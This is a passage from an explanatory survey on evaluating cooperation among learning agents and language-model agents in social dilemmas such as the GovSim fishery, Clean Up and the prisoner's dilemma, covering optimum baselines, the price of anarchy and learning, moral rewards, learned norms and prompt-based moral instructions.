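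The researchers compared seven learning algorithms, which differed in what the controllers could observe and communicate. Most of the resulting systems were inefficient at equilibrium. But when each controller's reward included part of its neighbours' rewards, one algorithm reached a stable outcome in which cooperation was best for every controller and for the system.

### Planning with full knowledge of the environment

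When there is no formula, an evaluator who knows the environment's rules can compute the optimum by working backwards from the last round. For the GovSim fishery, let V(h, n) be the most the group can catch in the remaining n months if the lake holds h tons. Ignoring the collapse level for simplicity,

V(h, n) = max over x of [x + V(min(2(h − x), 100), n − 1)]

where x is the group's catch this month and V(h, 0) is zero. A computer fills in the values for one remaining month, then two, and so on up to 12. With whole tons, it has to check about 62,000 combinations of month, stock and catch, which takes well under a second. The result is again 650.

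Exact planning requires rapidly increasing computation in more complex games. An orchard with 60 places where an apple can grow has 2⁶⁰ possible arrangements of apples, about a billion billion, even before counting the agents' positions. Exact planning is therefore practical only in small games or simplified models, such as the energy commons with its single shared reserve.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that if all agents share one payoff, a central planner can treat them as a single decision-maker that chooses everyone's actions. Independent learners can't do this, because several joint plans may be equally good and each agent must choose actions that fit the others' choices.

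For example, when 100 agents share a full GovSim lake, a planner can choose which 50 take one ton each. Identical agents that cannot communicate have no way to agree on which 50. If each flips a coin to decide whether to take a ton, the group takes more than 50 tons nearly half the time. Even unselfish agents would then fall short of the planner's result, so the gap would partly reflect a lack of communication.

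### Training every agent on the group's reward

In a large game, evaluators usually train agents to maximise the group's total reward and use the total they reach as the cooperative baseline. This requires no formula or planner, but learning can fail for reasons unrelated to selfishness. The *SocialJax* experiments compared several degrees of reward sharing. In the table, "half weight" means that another agent's reward counts half as much to an agent as its own.

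| Game | Own reward only | Half weight on others | Fully shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |

In Gift Refinement, agents give tokens to others, which makes the tokens more valuable. Full reward sharing gave the highest return in that game and in Harvest. In Clean Up, however, agents that shared rewards fully earned 970, only a little over half as much as agents that gave others' rewards half weight. An evaluator who had used 970 as the best possible result would have given the half-weight agents a score of 184%.

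The researchers suggest two reasons why full sharing can be worse. An agent that receives only the group's total has trouble working out which of its own actions helped (the credit assignment problem). It may also receive plenty of reward while the others do the work, so it never learns to contribute (the lazy agent problem). If each agent's own apples count for more, the link between its actions and its reward is easier to learn.

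No training method was best in every environment. Another method in *SocialJax* penalises an agent when the balance between its own reward and the other agents' average reward differs from a target. With the most altruistic target, groups earned 1,411 in Clean Up, more than with a fully shared reward. In Harvest: Open, they earned only 255, compared with 420 with a fully shared reward. Results also varied between runs of the same method. For example, the 1,780 in Clean Up has a standard deviation of 340.

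It is therefore safer to train groups in several ways and call the highest average the best known result, since the true optimum may be higher. If a formula gives an upper limit, such as 650 tons for the fishery, the evaluator can report both numbers, and the optimum must lie between them.

Training one agent alone is another useful check. In Willis and colleagues' Harvest experiments, a single agent earned more than any group's total. A group should in principle be able to at least match that, for example by letting one member do all the harvesting, so even the groups of two to four agents that kept their harvest high were below the optimum. Willis and colleagues also caution that steady reward in Clean Up does not show that agents are cleaning the river as well as they could.

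Training also takes a lot of computation. On one graphics processor with 14 ordinary processor cores, *SocialJax* completes a billion steps of a simple coin-collecting game in about three hours. An older suite, Melting Pot 2.0, took roughly 150 or 1,300 hours for the same training, depending on the software library. Testing five degrees of sharing three times each would take about two days with *SocialJax* and at least three months with Melting Pot 2.0.

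Evaluators of language models with fixed weights can't use this method directly. They can tell each model to maximise the group's total, but the result depends on how well the models follow that instruction and may be far from the best possible outcome.

### Using human groups

Human groups provide a different kind of baseline, showing what real groups can achieve under the same rules, with the same limited view and the same opportunities to talk as the agents. The study that compared people with GPT-4 agents after shocks to an apple orchard used this baseline. Researchers have to recruit and pay participants, and run new sessions whenever the rules change.

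However, people do not always play these games well. In the collective-risk game, human groups missed the target half the time, even at a 90% risk of catastrophe. Agents that succeeded in 60% of games would beat this human baseline but still fail in 40%. Piatti and colleagues based GovSim's scores on the rules of the game rather than on human performance, though their platform also allows people to take part.

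### The price of anarchy

Game theorists express the cost of selfishness as a ratio. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. When agents try to reduce a cost, such as travel time, the price of anarchy is

total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium / lowest possible total cost

When agents collect rewards, the ratio is the highest possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. In both cases, a ratio of 1 means that selfishness does not make the group worse off.

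A classic example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers choose between two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 if half do, and so on in proportion. A selfish driver always prefers the narrow road, because it is never slower, so everyone takes it and everyone needs 60 minutes. If the drivers split evenly, half would need 60 minutes and half 30, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 1.33.

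For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the price of anarchy is 6/2, or 3. For the GovSim fishery, it is 650/100, or 6.5.

The price of anarchy depends on where the payoff scale starts, which makes it hard to compare across games. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma rose by 10, each player would face the same choice, but the price of anarchy would fall to 26/22, or 1.18. The normalised score would stay the same. In the *SocialJax* version of Clean Up, where selfish agents earned nothing, computing the ratio would require dividing by zero.

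### The price of learning

Agents that are still learning may not be at an equilibrium. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, propose a measure for this case, the price of learning. It replaces the equilibrium with the policies that the agents have at time t:

price of learning at time t = expected total cost under the agents' current policies / lowest possible total cost

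Suppose Pigou's drivers start by choosing at random and gradually learn to prefer the narrow road.

| Share on the narrow road | Average journey | Price of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 minutes | 1.00 |
| 80% | 50.4 minutes | 1.12 |
| 100% | 60 minutes | 1.33 |

The group starts at the optimum by accident and does worse as its members learn. A researcher who measured only the price of anarchy would miss this decline, because that measure captures only the outcome at the end of learning.

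Learning agents can also fall short of the best outcome when the equilibrium is perfectly efficient. Michailidis and colleagues simulated 200 commuters who use Q-learning to choose routes through a simplified Amsterdam metro, half starting in the west and half in the east. They tested the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, the network with that line, and a network with a further, hypothetical line. The price of anarchy was 1 in all three, but in the first network the price of learning rose well above 1 before the commuters settled into efficient routes. In the third, when one group learned faster than the other, the price of learning sometimes stayed above 1 even after the commuters' behaviour had stabilised.

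Neither ratio measures how costs are divided. In the oldest network, the average cost of a journey at equilibrium was about 62 from the west and 35 from the east, although the price of anarchy was 1. In a smaller road network, giving the two groups different learning rates left the price of learning about the same, but the slower learners had longer journeys.

### Estimating the price of anarchy during training

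Both ratios require the best possible total, and the price of anarchy also requires the worst equilibrium. In most large games, researchers can compute neither. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, developed a method that uses an estimate each agent can make while it learns. They consider only the short path between the agents' current policies and their policies after the next learning step. Along that path, the price of anarchy is at most the largest of the agents' individual values of

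1 + Δt × max(0, d(log fᵢ)/dt + ‖∇fᵢ‖² / (μ fᵢ))

Here fᵢ is the loss agent i tries to reduce, Δt is the size of the learning step, and μ is a constant the researchers choose. The first term in the brackets is positive when the agent's loss is rising. The second is large when the agent could still reduce its loss quickly by changing its own policy. The bound is approximate and holds only for small steps.

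The agents use this estimate to set how much weight they give one another's losses. Each starts with a weight of 99% on its own loss and spreads the rest over the others. The weights that each agent controls always add up to 100%, so the agents can redistribute losses but not create or remove them. In reinforcement learning, where the exact slopes are unavailable, an agent makes a small random change to its weights and trains with it for a while. If its return falls, it moves its weights in the opposite direction.

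Gemp and colleagues tested D3C in five settings. In one, four drivers each need 65 minutes to reach their destination until a shortcut opens. Each driver then has a reason to take it, and all four trips take 80 minutes. Selfish learners settled on the 80-minute outcome, a price of anarchy of 1.23, while groups using D3C came close to the best average travel time. In a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, D3C reduced the price of anarchy from 1.11 to 1. In a coin-collecting game, it brought groups close to the return of fully cooperative agents, and in Clean Up it raised both the group's total reward and individual rewards.

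The estimate is useful for training but cannot replace a cooperative baseline. If selfish agents settle into a bad equilibrium, their losses stop changing and none of them can improve alone. Both terms in the brackets are then zero and the bound equals 1, however much the group could gain by cooperating. Gemp and colleagues therefore compared D3C's performance in Clean Up with that of agents trained on the group's total return, which they describe as the best possible baseline. The later *SocialJax* results suggest that such a baseline can be too low, although those experiments used a different learning algorithm and version of the game.

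### The best outcome depends on the objective

In the five-player Clean Up experiments, agents trained on the group's total return always divided the work the same way. Three collected apples, while the other two cleaned the river and gave up their own rewards. D3C agents took turns, and all five earned something. Which result is better depends on whether the objective is the highest total or the best outcome for the worst-off member. Gemp and colleagues also derive a version of their bound for the worst-off member's outcome, which uses the largest individual loss instead of the sum of all losses.

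In a variation on the GovSim fishery, three reasonable objectives can lead to three different policies. Suppose one of the five agents earns 2 points per ton caught and the others earn 1.

| Objective | Policy | Total points | Worst-off agent | Lake after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | The high earner catches all 650 tons | 1,300 | 0 | Empty |
| Best result for the worst-off agent | Catch 650 tons and equalise points | 722 | 144 | Empty |
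| Keep the lake full for the future, then equalise points | Catch 600 tons and equalise points | 667 | 133 | 100 tons |

To equalise points, the high earner catches half as much as each of the others. The second group's total is 56% of the best total, shown in the first row, but its worst-off member gets the best result possible. An evaluator who used the wrong baseline would conclude that this group had cooperated poorly.

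Resource survival also has to be paired with a second objective, because a group that catches nothing keeps the lake full forever. Something similar happened in the *SocialJax* version of Harvest. Agents trained with the most altruistic target left about 38 apples on the map, compared with 24 for agents that fully shared their rewards. But the altruistic agents earned 255, compared with 420 for the reward-sharing agents, partly because the altruistic agents sometimes left apples for others to pick.

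## Comparing reinforcement learners that have norms or moral rewards

Suppose five selfish agents in the GovSim fishery catch 100 tons of fish in a year, and five agents that lose reward for overfishing catch 400. The penalty seems to have worked, but the comparison doesn't show why the second group fell short of the 650 tons the lake can yield. Those agents might still put too much weight on their own catch, or have trouble learning to fish well together.

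### Four arms in one environment

Evaluators can tell these explanations apart by running three groups of learners in the same environment and computing the optimum as a fourth result. Below, an "arm" is one condition in the experiment, and every catch except the optimum is invented.

| Arm | What the agents maximise | Total catch |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Each agent's own reward | 100 |
| Moral or norm | Own reward plus a moral term, or own reward under a norm | 400 |
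| Summed reward | The group's total reward | 450 |
| Optimum | Nobody learns: the evaluator computes the best total | 650 |

The moral term recovers 300 of the 550 tons (55%) between the selfish result and the optimum. Training every agent on the group's total adds only 50 more, so a stronger moral term would probably not help much. The remaining 200 tons are lost even when no agent has a selfish reason to overfish, which may reflect the coordination problem that Garrido-Merchán describes.

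The selfish arm should use the same learning algorithm as the other arms. A more advanced algorithm does not by itself remove the dilemma. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) points out that modern refinements still optimise each agent's own return, which conflicts with the group's welfare in a social dilemma.

Guo and colleagues note that agents that share one reward have trouble learning which of their own actions helped, so the summed-reward arm cannot replace the optimum. A moral arm that keeps some weight on each agent's own reward may therefore do better than the summed-reward arm.

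Some studies also need a control in which no agents learn, because the effect of selection could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of learning. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) simulates 100 agents that can die and reproduce. Agents that learned from praise and blame did only marginally better than agents that did not learn. Traits also shifted in the population without learning, because the most self-sacrificing agents died more often and left fewer offspring.

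### Moral rewards and moral constraints as formulas

With a moral reward, an agent chooses its policy to maximise

expected sum of γ^t × (r + λm)

where r is its own reward at step t, m is the moral term and λ is the weight on that term. With a moral constraint, it maximises

expected sum of γ^t × r, subject to: expected number of violations ≤ d

where d is the cap.

Suppose an agent can raid a protected spawning ground up to ten times per episode and earns 2 units per raid. If each raid also has a moral term of −1, weighted by λ = 3, the net reward per raid is −1 and the agent stays away. If the price of fish doubles, a raid earns 4 units, the net reward rises to 1, and an agent that continues to learn will raid all ten times. Under a cap of one raid per episode, the agent would raid once at either price, and a cap of zero would ban raids.

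An agent can meet a cap of one expected violation per episode by raiding ten times in every tenth episode and not at all in the others. An evaluator should therefore report the distribution of violations as well as their mean.

A common way to train agents under a constraint is to adjust the penalty until the cap holds:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (violations − d))

where η sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent violates the rule too often and falls when it has room to spare. In the example, λ would have to rise to about 4 after the price doubled. Training of this kind enforces the cap only approximately, and only with the partners and conditions the agent has met. A filter that removes the forbidden action works everywhere, but the designer must be able to identify that action in advance.

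Combining several moral terms in one reward makes it harder to tell which of them mattered. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) uses a separate penalty term for each of three kinds of failure, so researchers can remove one term at a time and see what changes.

### Moral rewards in two-player games

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) replaced agents' game payoffs with rewards based on moral theories. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the volunteer's dilemma. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The table gives the rewards in their version of the prisoner's dilemma.

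| Agent's move, opponent's move | Selfish (game payoff) | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The equality reward is

1 − |own payoff − opponent's payoff| / (own payoff + opponent's payoff)

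and the kindness reward is 5 for any cooperative move. A deontological agent, which follows a duty, loses 5 if it defects on an opponent that cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise receives 0. A mixed agent receives the average of the equality reward and a kindness reward scaled down to 1.

Each agent used Q-learning and saw only the previous pair of moves. Exploration fell steadily from fully random play to none over 10,000 rounds, and the researchers ran every pairing 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents learned to defect against everyone. By the end, utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated with one another and with selfish agents, which exploited them.

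For most of these agents, the result follows almost directly from the rewards. A utilitarian agent gains 1 by cooperating whatever its opponent does, and it also does better by cooperating in the other two games. It faces no dilemma, so its cooperation mainly confirms that the learning algorithm works. The mixed agent also earns more by cooperating, 1 instead of 0.2 against a cooperator and 0.7 instead of 0.5 against a defector.

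The deontological agent, by contrast, earns 0 for either move once its opponent has defected, and neither move leaves it better placed for later rounds. Its reward therefore does not favor continued cooperation with a selfish agent, and the cooperation it showed probably depends on how the program breaks ties.

The equality reward is the same for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation, and pairs of equality agents ended in mutual defection in half the runs. They also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, although they would have earned more by cooperating. With longer training, they slowly learned to cooperate.

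The selfish agents had not always finished learning either. In the stag hunt, a selfish agent earns 5 by cooperating with a cooperator and 4 by defecting. Yet in up to 43% of runs, selfish agents defected against moral partners that always cooperated. Comparing moral agents with these selfish agents would partly measure the selfish agents' mistakes.

The matrix games make the other two arms easy to supply. A pair of utilitarian agents is already a summed-reward arm, and mutual cooperation gives the highest total in all three games. For the prisoner's dilemma, the final behaviour would give these returns over 10,000 rounds, ignoring early exploration:

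| Pair | Total return | Lower of the two returns |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| One utilitarian and one selfish agent | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Two utilitarian agents | 60,000 | 30,000 |

Replacing one selfish agent with a utilitarian raises the total return but halves the return of the worse-off player. Whether the replacement is an improvement therefore depends on the group objective.

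### Mixed populations that choose their partners

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), the agents also learned whom to play with. In every episode, each agent saw the others' latest moves, chose a partner and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent was selfish, one of the four single-principle moral types, or the antisocial opposite of one of those moral types. An anti-utilitarian agent, for example, tries to minimise the pair's total payoff. Each of the nine populations had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of every other type. The researchers ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

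Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority reached about 70% cooperation, and those with a deontological majority about 60%. Much of this cooperation follows from the mix of agents. In each population, ten of the 16 agents were utilitarian, deontological or kind. If those ten always cooperated, the other six never did, and all agents played equally often, the cooperation rate would be 63%.

The behaviour of the selfish agents is better evidence that moral agents influence others. These selfish agents mostly learned to defect, but cooperated nearly 40% of the time when equality agents were in the majority. With a utilitarian majority, their cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training.

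Deontological agents sought out defectors, which their designers had not intended. Their only penalty was for defecting on an agent that had just cooperated. Because 5% of their moves were random, they would defect by accident about 2.5% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.125 per game with a cooperator and zero with a defector. Nothing else affected their reward, so this small difference was enough to make them prefer defectors.

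These agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type, while the aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents they chose did especially well. The moral term had replaced the agents' own payoff in their reward. If the reward had been the sum of the two, a deontological agent would have earned about 3 by cooperating with a cooperator and at most 1 with a defector, giving it a strong reason to choose cooperators.

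The study has no population made up only of selfish agents. Its nine populations can be compared with one another, but they do not show whether adding moral agents raises cooperation above a selfish baseline. That baseline matters because, as Tennant and colleagues note, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi found in 2020 that purely selfish agents can learn to cooperate when they choose their partners.

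In this game, the cooperation rate over all moves determines the total reward, so total reward provides no independent check on cooperation. Two cooperators earn 6 between them, one cooperator and one defector earn 4, and two defectors earn 2. Each cooperative move therefore adds 2 to the total.

The two measures can rank populations differently when agents punish one another, because punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished. Suppose one population cooperates in 90% of moves and earns 5.6 per game before punishment. Its agents punish in one game out of five, each time reducing the combined payoff by 4, so it ends with 4.8 per game. A second population that cooperates in 80% of moves and punishes in one game out of 20 ends with 5.0.

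Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, found that populations ended with more cooperation when agents punished others for what they did to third parties than when agents punished only their own partners (direct punishment). But the populations with direct punishment earned significantly more in total.

### RAWL·E and the worst-off agent

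In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built agents, called RAWL·E, that try to improve the position of whoever is worst off. The philosopher John Rawls defended this principle, known as maximin. The agents forage for berries on a grid in groups of four. In the allotment version, each agent can harvest only its own plot, some plots grow more berries than others, and agents can throw berries to one another.

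An agent's well-being is roughly the number of steps it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries. Training works as follows:

1. The agent observes its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry and everyone's well-being.
2. It moves, eats or throws a berry, and receives the environment's reward.
3. It compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after its action.
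4. It adds 0.4 to its reward if the lowest value rose, subtracts 0.4 if it fell, and adds nothing if it stayed the same.
5. It learns from the combined reward and records the action together with the situation in which it took it.

The paper's formula for step 4 penalises any fall in the lowest well-being, even one caused only by the passage of time, but the text says an agent is penalised only if it could have improved the lowest well-being and chose not to. Agents could learn different behaviour under these two rules, and readers would have to inspect the published code to find out which one the researchers used.

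The program records a behaviour as a norm if 90% of the agents adopt it, which in a group of four means all of them. This does not show that the agents expected one another to behave that way. One such norm was to throw a berry when the agent had high health and a medium supply of berries and a neighbour had low well-being. Agents used cooperative norms more often in RAWL·E groups than in the comparison groups, with average counts of 42 and 26 respectively in the allotment version.

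Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 test episodes for each kind of group, each limited to 50 steps. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible and values of 0.8 or more are large.

| Allotment version | Comparison group | RAWL·E | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.58 |
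| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 3.09 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 0.64 |
| Fewest berries eaten by one agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 0.27 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 0.14 |
| Episode length (steps) | 47.36 | 48.19 | 0.11 |

Equality of well-being rose from 0.80 to 0.90. The paper's text gives the comparison group's total well-being as 20.60, but that is the RAWL·E figure for berries eaten. The table's figure of 51.50 must be right, because it yields the published effect size of 0.64, while 20.60 would yield about 3. Total well-being therefore rose by 16% rather than nearly tripling, as the text's figure implies.

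### A significant difference of less than one step

RAWL·E groups lasted 0.83 steps longer on average, and the researchers report this difference as statistically significant. Episode lengths varied with a standard deviation of about 7.3 steps. With 2,000 episodes per group, the standard error of the difference is

7.3 × √(2/2000) = 0.23 steps

so the difference is 3.6 standard errors, far more than chance would usually produce. With 100 episodes per group, the standard error would be about 1 step and the same difference would not be significant. The large sample shows that the difference is probably real, but it does not make the difference any larger.

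Episode length also depends only on the last survivor, because an episode ends when all four agents have died or after 50 steps. RAWL·E might have saved many lives that this measure missed, or very few, and a count of deaths would have shown which. The 50-step limit also censors the longest episodes, and the comparison groups were already within 2.64 steps of it on average.

The printed settings cannot have produced these results. Agents start with 5.0 health and lose 0.01 per step, so an agent that never ate would still have 4.5 after 50 steps. No episode could end early, yet the average lengths show that some did. The researchers also tried a loss of 0.1 per step, but a starving agent would still reach zero health only at step 50. The well-being figures have the same problem. Dividing 5.0 health by a loss of 0.01 gives 500 steps of life, but the lowest reported values average 7 and 11.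 The comparison may still be sound under the settings the program actually used.

The significance tests raise another doubt. The paper reports no significant difference in the fewest berries eaten, with an effect size of 0.27, but an effect of that size would almost certainly be significant with 2,000 independent episodes per group. The result would make sense if the researchers averaged the episodes and then compared the 50 steps. In that case, the effect sizes for well-being and berries reflect variation within an episode rather than ordinary differences between runs.

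Agents in the comparison group also had an incentive to share, since they earned 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent, just as RAWL·E agents did. The researchers cut RAWL·E agents' rewards for eating and foraging from 1.0 to 0.8 so that the moral sanction would not give them more reward overall. This made throwing more rewarding relative to eating, even before any sanction. To isolate the effect of maximin, the researchers would need another comparison group with the lower rewards but no sanction.

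The rise in the lowest well-being from 7.18 to 10.82 is hard to judge without knowing the best achievable value. It would close 76% of the gap if that value were 12, but only 11% if it were 40. Training a group solely to maximise its lowest well-being would at least give a best known result for comparison.

### Norms learned from sanctions

RAWL·E agents receive their moral principle from the designer, but an agent can instead learn what its group approves of. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent sees each punishment that occurs but otherwise learns on its own. A classifier inside each agent learns from these punishments to label behaviour as approved or disapproved. The agent is also motivated to punish in line with the group's labels.

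This can make punishment consistent across a population. If agents mostly punish those who strip apple patches, a newcomer's classifier learns to label that behaviour as disapproved, and the newcomer starts to punish it too. An agent that strips patches then faces punishment from everyone it meets. Vinitsky and colleagues found that norms emerged in these populations and investigated when the norms helped the group.

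The classifier would learn a harmful pattern of punishment in the same way. If the group mostly punished agents for cleaning the river, newcomers would learn to disapprove of cleaning. Woodgate and colleagues object more generally to learning ethics from existing behaviour, because a society may not behave as it should. An evaluator should therefore measure agreement about what to punish separately from the group's reward and the state of its resource.

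### Norms inferred from behaviour

Agents can also infer norms without seeing any punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), a newcomer was given a list of 68 possible rules and watched three experienced agents. It assumed that the others pursued their own interests but might also be following a shared set of norms. When an agent passed up a benefit, the newcomer became more confident in a rule that would explain this.

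Suppose the newcomer starts with a 5% belief that the group forbids picking apples from sparse patches. It then sees an agent walk past an apple in a sparse patch, which is three times as likely if the rule exists. By Bayes' rule, the odds triple, and the belief rises to 14%. It reaches 93% after five such observations in total and 97% after six.

A believed norm then affects the agent's reward. In simplified form, an agent considering an action that would break one rule expects

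own reward − (belief in the rule × cost of breaking it)

Suppose an apple is worth 1 and the penalty for breaking a norm is 5. If the agent thinks there is a 14% chance that a norm forbids picking the apple, the expected penalty is 0.7 and it picks the apple. At 93%, the expected penalty is 4.65 and it leaves the apple alone. The expected penalty works like a moral reward whose weight grows with the evidence for the norm. To make computation easier, the researchers used simpler rules, such as obeying any norm whose probability passed a threshold.

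The environment combined apple patches, a river that needed cleaning and marked territories. The experienced agents followed five norms, including rules for cleaning the river and paying its cleaners. The newcomer learned most of these norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. It did not reliably learn the duty to pay cleaners, probably because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

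The newcomer also came to believe in many rules that nobody was following. By the end, it had identified 83% of the five active norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. At these rates, it would believe in about four real norms and nine false ones. For example, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was very dirty, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so it never saw anyone move under those conditions.

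To test whether norms helped the group, the researchers compared runs with all five norms to runs with none. With norms, the group's total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried up, whereas the number of dried-up fields rose quickly without them. The cleaning duties seemed to matter most, while the ban on picking in sparse areas had little effect, perhaps because the apples the agents gave up offset the gain in regrowth.

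The runs without norms serve as the selfish condition, although these agents planned with a model of the environment instead of learning a policy from reward. The researchers chose norms that should help and gave agents a strong motivation to obey them, so the experiment shows that helpful norms improve results when agents follow them. It does not show how close the group came to the best result. When agents started without norms and developed their own, many of the rules they settled on served no purpose. A group can therefore agree on norms and follow them without managing its resource any better.

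How long agents live can also affect whether norms persist. In a further test that replaced old agents with newcomers, a ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but agents did not reliably pass on duties such as cleaning even when they lived for 600 steps. A short test with fixed members would not show this decline.

Learners may also fail to reach cooperation that is possible in theory. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, norms are rules for assigning good or bad reputations to members of a majority and a minority group. Independent reinforcement learners reached fair cooperation under fewer of these norms than the mathematical analysis of equilibria suggested.

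### Scoring agents on what they were trained to raise

When researchers compare agents on a quantity that some of them were trained to raise, a good score mostly shows that the training worked. In the 2023 matrix games, two of the three outcome measures were the utilitarian and equality rewards added up over time. Some of the equality agents had not finished learning, so as a group they still did worse on equality than the other moral agents.

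An agent's own moral reward can be misleading. The deontological agents studied in 2024 often scored well on theirs, especially when they were in the majority, even while antisocial agents exploited them.

RAWL·E's clearest improvements are also in well-being, the quantity on which its sanction is based. The paper reports no significant difference in the number of berries eaten, a more independent measure, for either the total or the lowest amount. Because well-being counts berries that agents carry but have not eaten, it can improve without anyone eating more.

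Evaluators can reduce this problem by scoring every arm on measures that none of them learned to maximise, such as deaths or the remaining stock. They also need to compare the group's result with both a selfish baseline and an optimum. The 2026 study of the energy commons computed both, but for language-model agents.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports welfare as a normalised percentage alongside a separate measure of cooperation for each game. In a threshold public goods game, an unoptimised Qwen3-4B model never reached the threshold exactly but still scored 72.7% on welfare. If the scale were reset so that 72.7% counted as zero, a later score of 96.3% would become 86%. In a trust game, one optimisation method raised the share of choices that matched the paper's "state-optimal policy" from 12.8% to 100% but lowered welfare from 93.5% to 60.1%, so the first measure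 alone would make the method look perfect.

### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together can come to depend on one another's habits. Four foragers might learn to throw berries only to the neighbour on their left, which works until a new agent joins. They might also never have met an agent that takes berries and gives none back. Testing them with their training partners would reveal neither weakness.

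Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, tests for this problem. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test scenario combines a substrate, which is the physical environment and its rules, with a background population of agents. The agents under test, called the focal population, know the substrate from training but have never met the background agents. A scenario usually mixes background agents with familiar ones, and the focal agents must play it without further training.

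*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the original suite, which had about 85 scenarios. The suite's designers planned to add stronger background agents as learning methods improved. Evaluators should state which version they used, since the same focal population could score lower against newer background agents.

*CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates agents on four of Melting Pot's original games but leaves out the scenarios with strangers. The agents share a single reward, the sum of everyone's rewards. This setup is reasonable for a study of teamwork, but the results don't show how the agents and selfish partners would treat each other.

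The best score that agents with moral rewards can achieve also depends on who else is in the test group. In the 2023 prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn a total of 6 per round, but a utilitarian whose partner always defects can bring the total to at most 5, by cooperating and letting its partner exploit it. An evaluator who used 6 as the optimum would mark the utilitarian down for its partner's behaviour. If the objective were the payoff of the worse-off player, the utilitarian would do better to defect, because mutual defection gives that player 2 instead of 1.

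The evaluator also has to decide whose rewards count. If the score covers only the focal agents, they can raise it by exploiting generous strangers. Reporting the returns of both populations, along with the state of any shared resource, would show when this happens.

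## Comparing language-model agents given norms or moral instructions

A researcher can give a reinforcement learner a moral principle by changing its reward. Most of the language-model agents in these experiments don't learn from rewards. The researcher can instead write a standard of conduct into the prompt, let the agents form a rule among themselves, or train the model further, and each method needs its own comparison group.

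| How the standard arrives | Compare with | Hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | The same model with the original prompt | Model version, sampling settings, chances to talk, and the facts in the prompt |
| A rule the agents form by discussion, voting or imitation | The same agents without that channel | Starting instructions, information about the resource, and how much agents write before each choice |
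| Further training | The same model after equal training without the moral or group reward | Starting weights, training tasks, number of steps, and the test prompt |

Factual information is the hardest thing to hold fixed when comparing agents given different norms or moral instructions. An instruction to be fair to the others and take no more than 10 tons of fish contains both a value and a number, and if the fish in the lake then last longer, either could be the reason. Voting has a similar problem, because agents that draft and compare proposals probably think about the lake more than agents that only fish. Further training can also teach a model how a game works, even if its reward has no moral term.

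### GovSim's universalization experiment

Universalization is the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues applied it by adding one sentence to the memory of every GovSim agent: if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink next month. The researchers suspected that models overfished because they failed to account for the long-term effects of greed on the group, and expected the sentence to make those effects more salient.

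The experiment tested 14 models in the fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios, with five runs for each combination of model and scenario. In two of the 42 combinations, groups lasted the full year without the sentence. Across the other 40, the sentence raised mean survival time by 4 months, mean catch by 29 units per agent and efficiency by 24 percentage points. The number of combinations in which every run lasted the year rose from two to 12.

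The mean increase in survival time, calculated from the published tables, was about 6 months in the fishery, 4 in the pasture and 3 in the pollution scenario. The table below shows five models in the fishery. The second column gives each model's score on the GovSim skills test for finding the sustainability threshold, assuming equal catches. The last column shows where the group's total catch falls between the selfish baseline of 100 tons and the optimum of 650.

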